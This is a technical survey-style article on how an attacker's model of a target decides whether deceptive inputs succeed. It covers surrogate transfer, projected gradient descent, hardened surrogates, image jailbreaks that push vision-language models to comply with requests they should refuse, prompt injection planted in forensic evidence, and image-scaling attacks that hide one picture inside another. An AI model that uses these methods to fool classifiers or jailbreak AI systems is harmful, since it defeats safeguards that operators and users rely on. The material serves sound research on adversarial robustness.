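# How an attacker's model of a target determines whether deceptive inputs succeed

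## The observer, the attacker and what the attacker can know

A deceptive input is one that an attacker builds to make an observer believe something false that the attacker has chosen. Spammers add innocuous words to a message so that a filter will class it as ordinary mail, and researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs to make a vision system misread them. Machine learning researchers usually call such inputs adversarial examples. Many papers date them to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes almost too small to see could make deep networks mislabel photographs. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, defeated simple spam filters with a few well-chosen edits that left the message readable.

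The observer, or target, may be a classifier, a state estimator, a language-model agent or a person. A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories. A state estimator uses a stream of noisy sensor readings to keep a running estimate of, for example, a drone's position. A language-model agent is a large language model that reads material such as web pages and email and acts on it with software tools. An attacker may plant instructions in that material, a method called prompt injection. In every case, the attacker has to predict what the target will receive and what it will conclude. He bases this prediction on a model of the target, which may be an exact copy, a rough imitation or a hunch.

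### From the world to an action

In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a computer-security survey, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describe a machine-learning system in use as a pipeline. Sensors or databases supply raw data, software converts it into the form the model needs, the model computes an output, and a person or another system acts on that output. In a self-driving car, the camera supplies video, the model outputs "stop sign", and the car brakes.

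The same chain applies to the other targets. A state of the world, *s*, passes through an observation channel, *c*. The channel includes everything between the world and the target's reasoning, such as lenses, microphones, image resizing, text formatting and the human eye. An inference rule, *g*, turns the channel's output into a belief, *g*(*c*(*s*)), which leads to an action. For a machine, "belief" means only the label, estimate or text that later steps rely on.

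An attacker can interfere with the collection and processing of data, with the model or with its outputs. Poisoning the training data changes the inference rule, while tampering with the output doesn't require changing any belief. A deceptive input does not change the rule. The attacker alters either the scene itself, as with the stickers, or the signal on its way to the model, for instance by editing an image file or feeding a false reading into a sensor.

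To choose his input *s*′, the attacker needs a guess at the channel, *ĉ*, and a guess at the rule, *ĝ*. He picks *s*′ so that *ĝ*(*ĉ*(*s*′)) is the belief he wants. The target computes *g*(*c*(*s*′)), and the attack fails if the result is a different belief. A good guess at the rule does not make up for a bad guess at the channel. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that runs a suspect program and monitors its behavior. If an attacker disguises the program by adding code that never executes, the detector records the same behavior and gives the same verdict.

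### A worked example

Suppose a buyer is weighing a seller's claim that somebody else is about to take the flat. Her prior odds that the claim is true are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and she will make an offer once she thinks it more likely true than false. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable she thinks the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable she thinks it would be if the claim were false. She will therefore make an offer only if the ratio is above 4, which raises her probability above 50%.

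The claim is false, and the seller stages a phone call in her hearing. He thinks the call has a likelihood ratio of 9, which would raise her odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, and lead her to make the offer. But her belief depends on the ratio she assigns to the call. If she supposes that sellers take such calls nearly as often when nobody else is interested, she may give it a ratio of only 1.5. Her belief then rises to 27%, and the deception fails. If she finds the timing suspicious and gives the call a ratio of 0.5, her belief falls to 11%, and the seller would have done better to say nothing.

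Some errors in his model are harmless. Had she given the call a ratio of 5, she would have reached 56% and acted as he wished, although his estimate of the ratio was off by nearly half. He can also fail despite judging the ratio correctly, if he is wrong about her prior odds or her threshold for acting. With prior odds of 1 to 12, a signal with a ratio of 9 would leave her at 43%. With her original prior odds but a threshold of 75%, she would need a ratio of more than 12. An attacker who is unsure of his model therefore has reason to aim well past the threshold, provided that the stronger signal does not itself arouse suspicion. For classifiers, Biggio and Roli assume an attacker who does this by using all the change he can make to push the score for the wrong class as high as possible, whereas much early work looked for the smallest change that flips the label.

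### Errors, budgets and success rates

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary in the United States. Its glossary uses "adversarial example" only for an input that causes an error. "Deceptive input" also covers failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

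A targeted attack aims to produce a particular false belief, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer. In *SoK*, a survey of what attackers on image classifiers know, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) define success formally. If *y* is the true label, *t* the label the attacker wants and *r* the target's answer, an untargeted attempt succeeds when *r* ≠ *y* and a targeted one when *r* = *t*. (Biggio and Roli call untargeted attacks "error-generic" and targeted ones "error-specific", because older security writing reserves "targeted" for attacks on chosen victims.) A targeted attacker needs to know more, because he must move the input into the region of one class, whereas an untargeted attacker can move it across whichever boundary is nearest. Deception in the full sense is always targeted, but much of the experimental evidence comes from untargeted attacks, including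 the results that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compare.

The perturbation budget is the limit on how far the attacker may change an input, measured by a stated norm. For images, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images treated as lists of numbers, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, is 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the range. One attack in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey has an ℓ0 budget that lets it completely rewrite 1,024 pixels. These norms only approximate what a human viewer would notice. Other kinds of input have different limits. Malware, for example, must still run after the attacker edits it. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring success at a series of budgets, because the more accurate of two classifiers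 may be the one whose accuracy collapses sooner as the budget grows.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. It needs a baseline, because targets also err when nobody is attacking them. The ordinary networks in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison mislabel 23% to 30% of unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection. Five networks hardened against attack mislabel 32% to 47%, because hardening reduces accuracy. If these errors were counted as successful attacks, unaltered photographs alone would give an untargeted success rate of 47% against the least accurate of the five.

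Fenaux and Kerschbaum correct for this by squaring the success rate and subtracting the square of the error rate on untouched inputs. One attack they list succeeds on 21.3% of images against a hardened classifier, but the classifier gets 15.1% wrong without any attack, so the corrected score is 0.023. Because the rates are squared, an equal gain scores higher against a worse classifier. The same six points over a baseline error rate of 60% would score about 0.08. It is simpler to report both rates. If the images that were already misclassified stay that way, this attack succeeded on about 7% of the images the classifier would otherwise have got right.

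For a targeted attack, the baseline is the rate at which unaltered inputs already lead to the chosen error, which is usually much lower than the rate of errors of any kind. In an experiment on people, a control group provides this baseline. For language models, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat sending the unaltered request as a special case of an attack. They also argue that a success rate estimates a probability, which has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have and what conditions he works under. Two rates can be compared only if they are valid measurements of comparable probabilities. A difference in the number of attempts can be enough to make a comparison invalid. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent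 attempts, so a paper that reports the best of fifty attempts measures something different from one that reports single attempts.

### What the attacker knows

Papernot and colleagues hold that the effectiveness of attacks on a deployed model depends largely on how much the attacker knows about the model and its use in the target environment. Biggio and Roli represent this knowledge as a tuple, θ = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*). *D* is the training data, *X* is the feature representation (the input properties the classifier considers), *f* is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and *w* is the set of parameters that training produced. A hat over a letter marks an estimate of that component.

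With perfect knowledge the attacker knows (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*), and his success shows the worst that can happen to the target. More often he has limited knowledge. He may know the features and the type of algorithm, collect data from a similar source and train his own classifier. His knowledge is then (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *ŵ*), or (*D̂*, *X*, *f̂*, *ŵ*) if he also has to guess the algorithm. The classifier he trains is a surrogate, a model he uses in place of the target, and an input built on the surrogate transfers if it also succeeds against the target. In the most limited case he has to estimate all four, (*D̂*, *X̂*, *f̂*, *ŵ*). Researchers call this case "zero knowledge", which Biggio and Roli think is misleading because the attacker always knows what the target is for. For example, anyone can work out without any access that a network that tells animals apart learned from pictures of animals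 and takes pixels as inputs.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access falls between the two, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. The terms have shifted over time. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues counted an attacker with "some information" about the model or its training data as white-box. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and its report describes a real-world case in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping,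 masking or blurring images, without computing anything.

The term "black-box" also obscures the difference between what the attacker knows about the model and what the system returns to any user. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, points to services that return gradients with each answer, which show how the output would change with each part of the input. The parameters stay secret, but the attacker learns far more than he would from a label alone. Knowledge can also come from outside the system. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) considers a suspect who expects investigators to run a language model over his seized files. A commercial forensic product ships with the same prompts and workflow for every customer, so a suspect who guesses which product the investigators use can study it and come close to full knowledge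 without access to the investigation, as long as his version matches theirs.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum show that attackers' knowledge cannot be ranked on a single scale, although this vocabulary suggests one. They sort the attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. Within a category, one piece of information ranks above another if the attacker can always compute the second from the first. The model's parameters rank above all other information about it, because an attacker who has them can run the model. A model's scores for every class rank above its label alone, because the label is the class with the highest score, while two models can agree on every label and still differ in their scores. The architecture and the scores cannot be ranked against each other, because neither can be computed from the other. Ranking information across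 categories is harder. Whether the training data are worth more to an attacker than the architecture has to be measured, and the success rates that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compile suggest that the answer depends on what else the attacker has. They also find that papers on transfer commonly assume the attacker knows the target's own training procedure without listing it as part of the attacker's knowledge.

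The tuple describes a trained classifier and applies to other targets only by analogy. For a state estimator, the attacker wants to know the equations and noise levels it assumes, and how large a residual (the gap between a sensor's measurement and the value the estimate implies) will raise an alarm. For a language-model agent, he wants the model, its operator's instructions and the workflow around it. A person has no parameters to copy, so the attacker works from what he knows of her expectations, her attention and her depth of mentalising, which is the number of levels of "she thinks that I think" that she can follow.

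### Knowledge of the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence in place. Vassilev and colleagues treat this knowledge as part of white-box access, while Fenaux and Kerschbaum put it in a separate category. They found that none of the 83 papers they gathered used it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers, objects to the term "adaptive" because security research already assumes that the attacker knows the defence. It instead calls an attacker who does not know the defence "naïve". That assumption follows from the older principle that a defence should still work after it is disclosed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, accordingly says that tests against attackers who ignore the defence have "very limited utility".

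Biggio and Roli describe a case that supports this. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built and attacked a detector for malicious PDF files. Against a nonlinear classifier, their most aggressive strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they conjectured that the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues then designed an attack for nonlinear classifiers that follows the gradient of the classifier's decision function. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

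## Computing a deceptive input from the target itself or from a surrogate

An attacker who has a copy of a classifier can calculate which changes to an input will mislead it, using the same mathematics used to train it. If the attacker has only a surrogate, they do the calculation on that and rely on the resulting input also misleading the target. Whether it does depends largely on whether the two models respond the same way to the same small changes.

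### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier typically gives every label a probability. Its designers train it with a loss function, which is large when the probability of the correct label is low. Neural networks commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a label with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 and a label with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss on the correct labels. An attacker who wants a targeted error instead changes the input to lower the loss on the label of his choice.

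The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises the loss ℓ(*t*, *x* + δ, *w*), where *x* is the original input, *t* the label he wants and *w* the target's parameters. The change must stay within the perturbation budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the result must be a valid input, which for an image means pixel values between 0 and 255. For an untargeted attack, he instead maximises the loss on the true label, ℓ(*y*, *x* + δ, *w*).

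A photograph has far too many pixels for him to try every combination of changes. He therefore uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel's value rose slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, follows this gradient in small steps. With an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from the original input, or from another point within the budget.
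2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the wanted label at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step, α, in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Reset any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the legal range, to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling or the allotted rounds run out.

Each round computes *x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ − α · sign(∇ℓ(*t*, *x*ₖ, *w*))), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that the attack keeps pushing up from 100 reaches 108 after four rounds and stays there. A pixel that starts at 250 stops at 255, the maximum pixel value.

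The best direction depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by the full amount, so only the sign of each pixel's gradient matters. Under a Euclidean (ℓ2) limit, the attacker changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Under a limit on the total change (ℓ1), the attacker changes only the pixels with the largest gradients. Whatever the norm, PGD can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so researchers often run it from several starting points.

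### What a wrong sign costs

A linear classifier illustrates how errors in the attacker's model can cause an attack to fail. Suppose a malware detector computes a score by multiplying four input values by the weights 0.5, −1, 2 and −0.5, then adding the products and a constant. It raises an alarm if the score is above zero. A malicious file scores 0.8, and the attacker can change each input value by up to 0.25.

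The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so the attacker can find the best change in one step. He lowers the values with positive weights and raises the values with negative weights, each by 0.25. This shifts the score by −0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.125 = −1.0, and the file passes. If he works from a surrogate instead, the outcome depends on which weight is wrong in the surrogate.

| Weights the attacker uses | Shift in the target's score | New score | Result |
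|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: (0.5, −1, 2, −0.5) | −1.0 | −0.2 | Decision flips |
| Wrong sign on the first: (−0.5, −1, 2, −0.5) | −0.75 | 0.05 | Attack just fails |
| Wrong sign on the third: (0.5, −1, −2, −0.5) | 0 | 0.8 | No effect |

A wrong sign reduces the shift by twice what the coordinate would have contributed, a loss of 0.25 for the first weight and 1.0 for the third. Errors in the size of a weight don't matter here, so a surrogate with weights (0.1, −3, 0.2, −7) leads to the perfect attack because all its signs are right. A budget of 0.2 per coordinate is enough with exact knowledge, and 0.27 is enough with the wrong sign on the first weight. No budget is enough for an attacker who has the wrong sign on the third. He also can't detect the mistake from the predicted shift, which is −1.0 for all three sets of weights in the table.

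### Perfect and limited knowledge of a malware detector

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) compared attackers with perfect and limited knowledge of detectors for malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF but adding one is easy, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, up to a limit of 50. The researchers set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files.

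With perfect knowledge, the attacker almost always got past a linear detector with 5 to 10 added keywords. He kept adding the keyword with the most helpful weight until its count reached the maximum of 100, then moved to the next. In the limited-knowledge test, he knew the features and the type of classifier but had to train a surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had trained on. His success rate was only slightly lower. The target had labelled those files for him, but the true labels gave similar results because the detectors were so accurate.

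Even with perfect knowledge of the target, the basic attack stalled on most malicious files when the target was a neural network. A network's score can be almost flat far from the decision boundary, which leaves the attacker with a gradient close to zero. Biggio and colleagues added a term, which they call mimicry, that pulls the file towards known legitimate files. It slowed the attack on linear detectors by making the path to the boundary less direct, but it was essential against the neural networks. Mimicry is also useful to an attacker with a surrogate, because it keeps the search near inputs well represented in the surrogate's training data, where the surrogate's scores are more reliable.

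### Gradient alignment

The cost of a bad surrogate has a general formula, which Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive for untargeted attacks. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about δ · ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient. An attacker who doesn't know ∇ℓ spends his whole Euclidean budget in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂, so that δ = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖. Substituting this gives

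Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The damage is the budget times the size of the target's gradient times the cosine. For an attacker with the target itself the cosine is 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box damage that he keeps when he works from a surrogate.

Whether a surrogate attack on the linear detector succeeds can depend on the norm that limits the changes. The changes in the table have a Euclidean length of 0.5. If that length is the only limit, an attacker who knows the exact weights can lower the score by 1.17. The surrogate with the wrong sign on the first weight has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the target and lowers the score by 1.07. It now succeeds because a Euclidean attack makes only a small change to a coordinate with a small weight. The surrogate with the wrong sign on the third weight has a cosine similarity of −0.45,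 and using it raises the score to 1.33, which makes the file look more malicious than before.

The formula is exact only for linear models. For other models, it is a good approximation when the change is small or the loss has little curvature. An attacker also can't calculate the cosine in advance, because that requires the target's gradient. An attacker who can query the target may be able to estimate the cosine.

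### What makes an attack transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested both terms of the formula and a third factor, the stability of the surrogate's loss. If retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample of similar data would change its loss a lot, an attack that exploits the details of that loss is unlikely to work on another model. They expected complex models to be worse surrogates because their loss is less stable, and more vulnerable targets because their gradients are larger.

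Their first task was telling handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 others, without querying the target. They then attacked 1,000 test digits, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each learning algorithm they trained a simple and a complex version, mostly by varying regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps the model smooth. The second task was detecting Android malware from 5,000 yes-or-no features. They attacked 1,000 malicious apps, adding up to 30 features to each and removing none, so that the app would still work.

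As predicted, the complex version of each algorithm was easier to fool as a target and worse as a surrogate. The p-values were 0.02 or less on both tasks, meaning that at least nine of the ten repetitions went the predicted way. The cosine between the gradients correlated with how much of the white-box error remained after transfer. On the digit task, a surrogate trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as one trained on all of it, which agrees with the PDF result. An attacker does better with a simple, strongly regularised surrogate, although the resulting attacks make larger and more visible changes.

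These comparisons are valid only between models of the same kind. In the digit experiment, for example, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. The vulnerability of random forests, which combine many decision trees, depended heavily on the budget. In the digit task, attacks built on most other models fooled them with small changes. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack changed the tree's output by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much harder to fool in the malware task, where the budget allowed changes to only a few features and most trees did not use them.

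### Surrogates trained on other data or other classes

In both of these studies, the surrogate learned from the same kind of data as the target and used the same labels. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* that real attackers often have neither. They imagine a hospital system that grades pain from patients' faces. Someone who wants to fake pain to obtain drugs can't query the system and doesn't know its labels, because medicine has many ways of classifying pain.

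Richards and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and varied how many classes and training images each pair shared, while keeping the size of each training set fixed. They ran untargeted PGD for up to 1,000 rounds and measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy on the shared classes. Whether more overlap correlated with more success depended on the dataset.

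| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the negative values. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results also varied more from run to run when the models shared fewer classes, so an attacker with one attempt would have little idea whether it would succeed.

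One remedy is to make the attack less dependent on any particular label. In each round, the attack computes a step with a random selection of the surrogate's outputs hidden, then averages the steps over 100 such selections. This prevents it from relying on easy confusions between labels the target may not have, such as two dog breeds. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, this removed nearly all the effect of class overlap, and success rose steadily with the proportion of shared images. An attacker can therefore test the attack with few shared classes and no shared images and treat the result as a lower bound on its success rate.

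In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found none designed for an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. They think this may be the most realistic case, since anyone can collect pictures from the internet but few can sample a company's private training data.

### Hardened models as surrogates

Adversarial training, which hardens a classifier by training it on attacked inputs, also appears to make it a better surrogate for attacking other models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, hardened 36 image classifiers and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. To measure how well attacks transfer, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger models as targets, each in an ordinary and a hardened version. The attacks were untargeted,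 used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and could change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255 (an ℓ∞ limit).

Attacks from ordinary surrogates reduced ordinary targets to an average accuracy of 32.9%, and attacks from hardened surrogates reduced them to 26.6%. The difference was much larger for hardened targets, which kept 48.1% accuracy against attacks from ordinary surrogates but only 13.2% against attacks from hardened ones. Anyone who tests a hardened model only with attacks from ordinary surrogates will therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

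Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the models rely on. Their maps of influential pixels show that an ordinary network responds to feather texture and background in an ostrich picture, while its hardened version responds to the head, body and legs. Most networks rely on the bird's body, but they may differ in which textures they use. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on a few example images. Deceptive inputs also transferred well between closely related architectures without hardening, which fits the idea that transfer depends on shared features.

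The hardened targets were not especially strong, because Awad and colleagues trained them against changes of at most 2 steps and then attacked them with 16. The results therefore don't show what would happen to a model hardened against the budget it faces. The basic idea was also not new in 2025, since Suya and colleagues had already listed adversarial training as a way to improve a surrogate.

Richards and colleagues had found something similar. When they hardened both the surrogate and the target, the target usually did worse under attack than an unhardened target attacked using an unhardened surrogate, by as much as 5.9 percentage points. The loss tended to be greater when the two models shared fewer classes. They concluded that hardening overfits to the attacks used in training. The later results suggest that the hardened surrogate may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate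 the two causes because both models were hardened together.

### Why targeted errors transfer less well

Most of these results concern untargeted attacks, where the surrogate only needs to indicate a direction that leads away from the correct label. For a targeted attack, it must also indicate where the target model places the label the attacker wants. Two models can agree on which changes stop an image from being classified as "dog" and still differ considerably on which changes make it a "teapot". *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that describe pictures, where the change must convey the chosen content to every model and not merely cause a mistake.

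*SGHA-Attack* (2026) measures both kinds of success on the same three vision-language models, which take pictures and text. The first figure in each cell below is the share of attacks that fooled the model at all, and the second is the share that produced the content the attacker wanted.

| Target | Basic loss: any error / chosen error | All four loss terms: any error / chosen error |
|---|---|---|
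| UniDiffuser | 91.1% / 48.2% | 99.8% / 89.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 93.5% / 70.6% | 99.4% / 94.7% |
| LLaVA | 67.7% / 27.6% | 99.6% / 96.4% |

The gap between the two rates was 23 to 43 percentage points with the basic loss and 3 to 10 points with the full attack, which also aligns the picture's features with those of the wanted content. For LLaVA, adding only a feature-alignment term to the basic loss raised targeted success from 27.6% to 92.9%. Much of the difficulty of targeted transfer therefore comes from the loss the attacker optimises on the surrogate.

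Attacks can also fail because the attacker stops too early. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled the surrogate in almost every case within a few rounds, while success against the target was still low. One targeted attack had succeeded on fewer than 20% of images after 40 rounds, the usual number, but reached nearly 80% when they let it run longer. An attacker who stops as soon as he has fooled the surrogate misses most of that gain. He can't rely on the surrogate's loss to decide when to stop either, because in an untargeted test against a hardened target, success peaked after about ten rounds while the loss went on improving. Success also depends on how much the attacker may alter the image. Halving the allowed change per pixel to 8 steps out of 255 brought success below 60% in some of the harder tests.

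Cross-entropy makes matters worse, because its gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds on the surrogate. The gradient with respect to the wanted label's raw score is proportional to one minus that label's probability, so once the surrogate gives the label 99%, the gradient is a hundredth of its maximum. A logit loss raises the raw score directly, and its gradient doesn't shrink. This is probably why it stands out in *Answer It or Not?* (2026), a study of images that change a model's response to harmful prompts but leave the model useful for ordinary ones. When the attacker had full access to the model, the attack worked more than 92% of the time on average. When the researchers built the images on BLIP-2 and tried them on InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, various published techniques for improving transfer helped little, but the logit loss nearly doubled targeted success.

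Targeted errors can transfer well between models that are similar enough. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random seed, then computed changes that would turn pictures of one class into a chosen other class. These changes worked about as often, or slightly less often, on networks that had not been used to compute them as on those that had. The attack was allowed to make large changes, but the result shows that targeted errors transfer less well as the surrogate and target become less alike.

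### Transfer between vision-language models

Many vision-language models have three parts: an encoder that turns a picture into numbers, an adapter that converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model. In 2024 this design seemed like it might resist transfer. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a large study of universal image jailbreaks, single pictures that lead a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A jailbreak is not quite a false belief, but its author also has to predict what the model will do. The study found no picture that transferred broadly, and found partial transfer only between models that began from identical parameters. Even between those models, it found no transfer when one had been trained in one stage and the other in two. A second team independently reached the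 same conclusion.

Gupta and colleagues tried to explain why picture jailbreaks failed to transfer when text jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers had transferred. Two models trained on similar data learn to give similar answers to the same input, but they may represent that input differently internally. A change to the input therefore affects both models, while a change to one model's internal representation may have no effect when applied to the other's. Gupta and colleagues regard text as the true input of a vision-language model and a picture as closer to a direct change to its internal representation.

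Two networks can compute exactly the same function even if one's internal representation is a rotated version of the other's. Any attack on the input then transfers perfectly between them. For an attack on the representation, the share of the damage that transfers is the cosine of the angle between the first network's output weights and a rotated copy of them. If the rotation is random, the attack pushes the second network in the opposite direction to the one intended half the time, and the average size of the cosine is about √(2/(π*H*)), where *H* is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%.

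Their experiments mostly agree. In the ten classifiers, changes to internal layers fooled the network they were computed on but rarely any other, with some exceptions at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. Using up to seven surrogates at once made no apparent difference. They also took 16 vision-language models that shared a common design, optimised a text jailbreak on two at a time and tested it on the other 14. The same text could succeed on every request with one model and on none with another. Jailbreaks worked better on models with the same underlying language model as the surrogates, while the type of image encoder seemed to make little difference, as expected in a test without pictures. Gupta and colleagues could also make image jailbreaks transfer, but only between models whose representations of pictures were already closely aligned.

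*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes poor transfer to the attack itself. It argues that cross-entropy produces a "spiky" loss, which makes the image overfit to its surrogate. Demontis and colleagues had found the same instability in complex classifiers. With a smoother loss and tighter constraints on the image, the paper's jailbreaks transferred much better. This result counts against the view that differences in internal geometry are an absolute barrier to transfer, although both explanations may be partly right.

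Pictures that only have to be misread transfer more easily. Many models use publicly available encoders such as CLIP, so an attacker can compute the picture against an encoder that resembles the target's. Jia and colleagues do this with several open encoders at once. They change a picture so that its overall features approach those of a second, chosen picture, and they also match small groups of patches between the two. They relax the match where a group has no good counterpart, because forcing it would exploit accidental similarities specific to one encoder. They vary brightness and colour balance during the computation for the same reason. They report that the method consistently outperformed the best earlier transfer attacks on both open models and commercial ones they could not inspect.

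Success rates for such attacks depend heavily on what counts as success. When a model describes a picture in its own words, researchers must judge whether the description is close enough to the attacker's goal, a looser test than checking for one label. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks* set a stricter goal, since its pictures had to control what the language model did as well as what it saw. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) shows the effect of the criterion in a single experiment on models that match pictures with captions. Its attack, built on a surrogate called ALBEF, pushed the right caption out of first place 57% of the time, compared with 36% for an older attack, but out of the top ten only 27% of the time.

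## How the target receives its input

An attacker who controls what reaches a classifier needs an accurate guess at the observation channel, *ĉ*, but only a crude guess at the inference rule, *ĝ*. Suppose a file shows a sloth to anyone who opens it, but is converted into an ordinary picture of a shark before it reaches the network. The classifier will probably label it a shark. The attacker can predict this without knowing the classifier's gradients, architecture or training data, because he only has to assume that it recognizes ordinary pictures of sharks.

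An attacker can exploit image scaling. Most image classifiers accept pictures of only one size, so software has to shrink larger photographs first. VGG19 and ResNet, two widely used networks, take 224 × 224 pixels, and InceptionV3 takes 299 × 299. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks on the scaling step, which researchers now call image-scaling attacks.

### Hiding one picture inside another

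The attacker starts with a large source picture, *S*, and a small picture, *H*, that he wants to hide in it. The altered file, *S* + Δ, must look like *S* at full size and become *H* after reduction. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, state the two requirements as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *H*‖∞ ≤ ε,

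with every pixel value of *S* + Δ between 0 and 255. Minimising Δ keeps the file close to the source. The constraint keeps every pixel of the reduced picture within ε of the hidden one, so ε is a tolerance here and not a perturbation budget. The classifier's loss and parameters appear nowhere. The common scaling methods compute weighted sums of pixels, which makes the constraints linear, and standard software can find the best solution without the risk of stalling that PGD runs.

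Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. If it reduces a picture of 896 × 896 pixels by four in each direction, it keeps 50,176 of the 802,816 pixels, or one in sixteen. An attacker who copies the hidden picture onto those positions changes 6.25% of the pixels and controls everything the classifier receives. With a reduction by ten in each direction, he would need to change only 1%.

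The attacker can get by with altering so few pixels only if he knows which ones the software keeps. If it keeps the third pixel of every four and he has altered the first, none of his changes get through and the classifier receives an unaltered picture of the sloth. If he has the wrong scaling factor, a few get through by coincidence. Suppose the file is 1,120 pixels wide and he alters every fifth pixel in each direction, expecting a reduction to 224, but the software reduces it to 280 by keeping every fourth. The altered and kept pixels coincide only at every twentieth pixel in each direction, so 4% of the reduced picture comes from the hidden one, as scattered dots.

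Other methods have the same weakness. Bilinear scaling, the default in TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted average of the four source pixels nearest to its centre. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) gives all four the same value, so their weights do not matter. To hide a 299 × 299 image of a shark in a 3,744 × 6,660 image of a sloth, he has to change about 1.4% of the larger image's pixels.

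Lohn also tested how much it helps an attacker to guess the target's input size correctly. He paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random and hid one of each pair in the other, so that the hidden photograph would appear when the file was reduced to 299 pixels. He then gave the files to InceptionV3, which uses that size, and to VGG16, which uses 224.

| | InceptionV3 (size guessed right) | VGG16 (size guessed wrong) |
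|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures labelled correctly | 86.9% | 71.3% |
| Altered files given the hidden picture's label | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Altered files given the visible picture's label | 0.2% | 34.3% |

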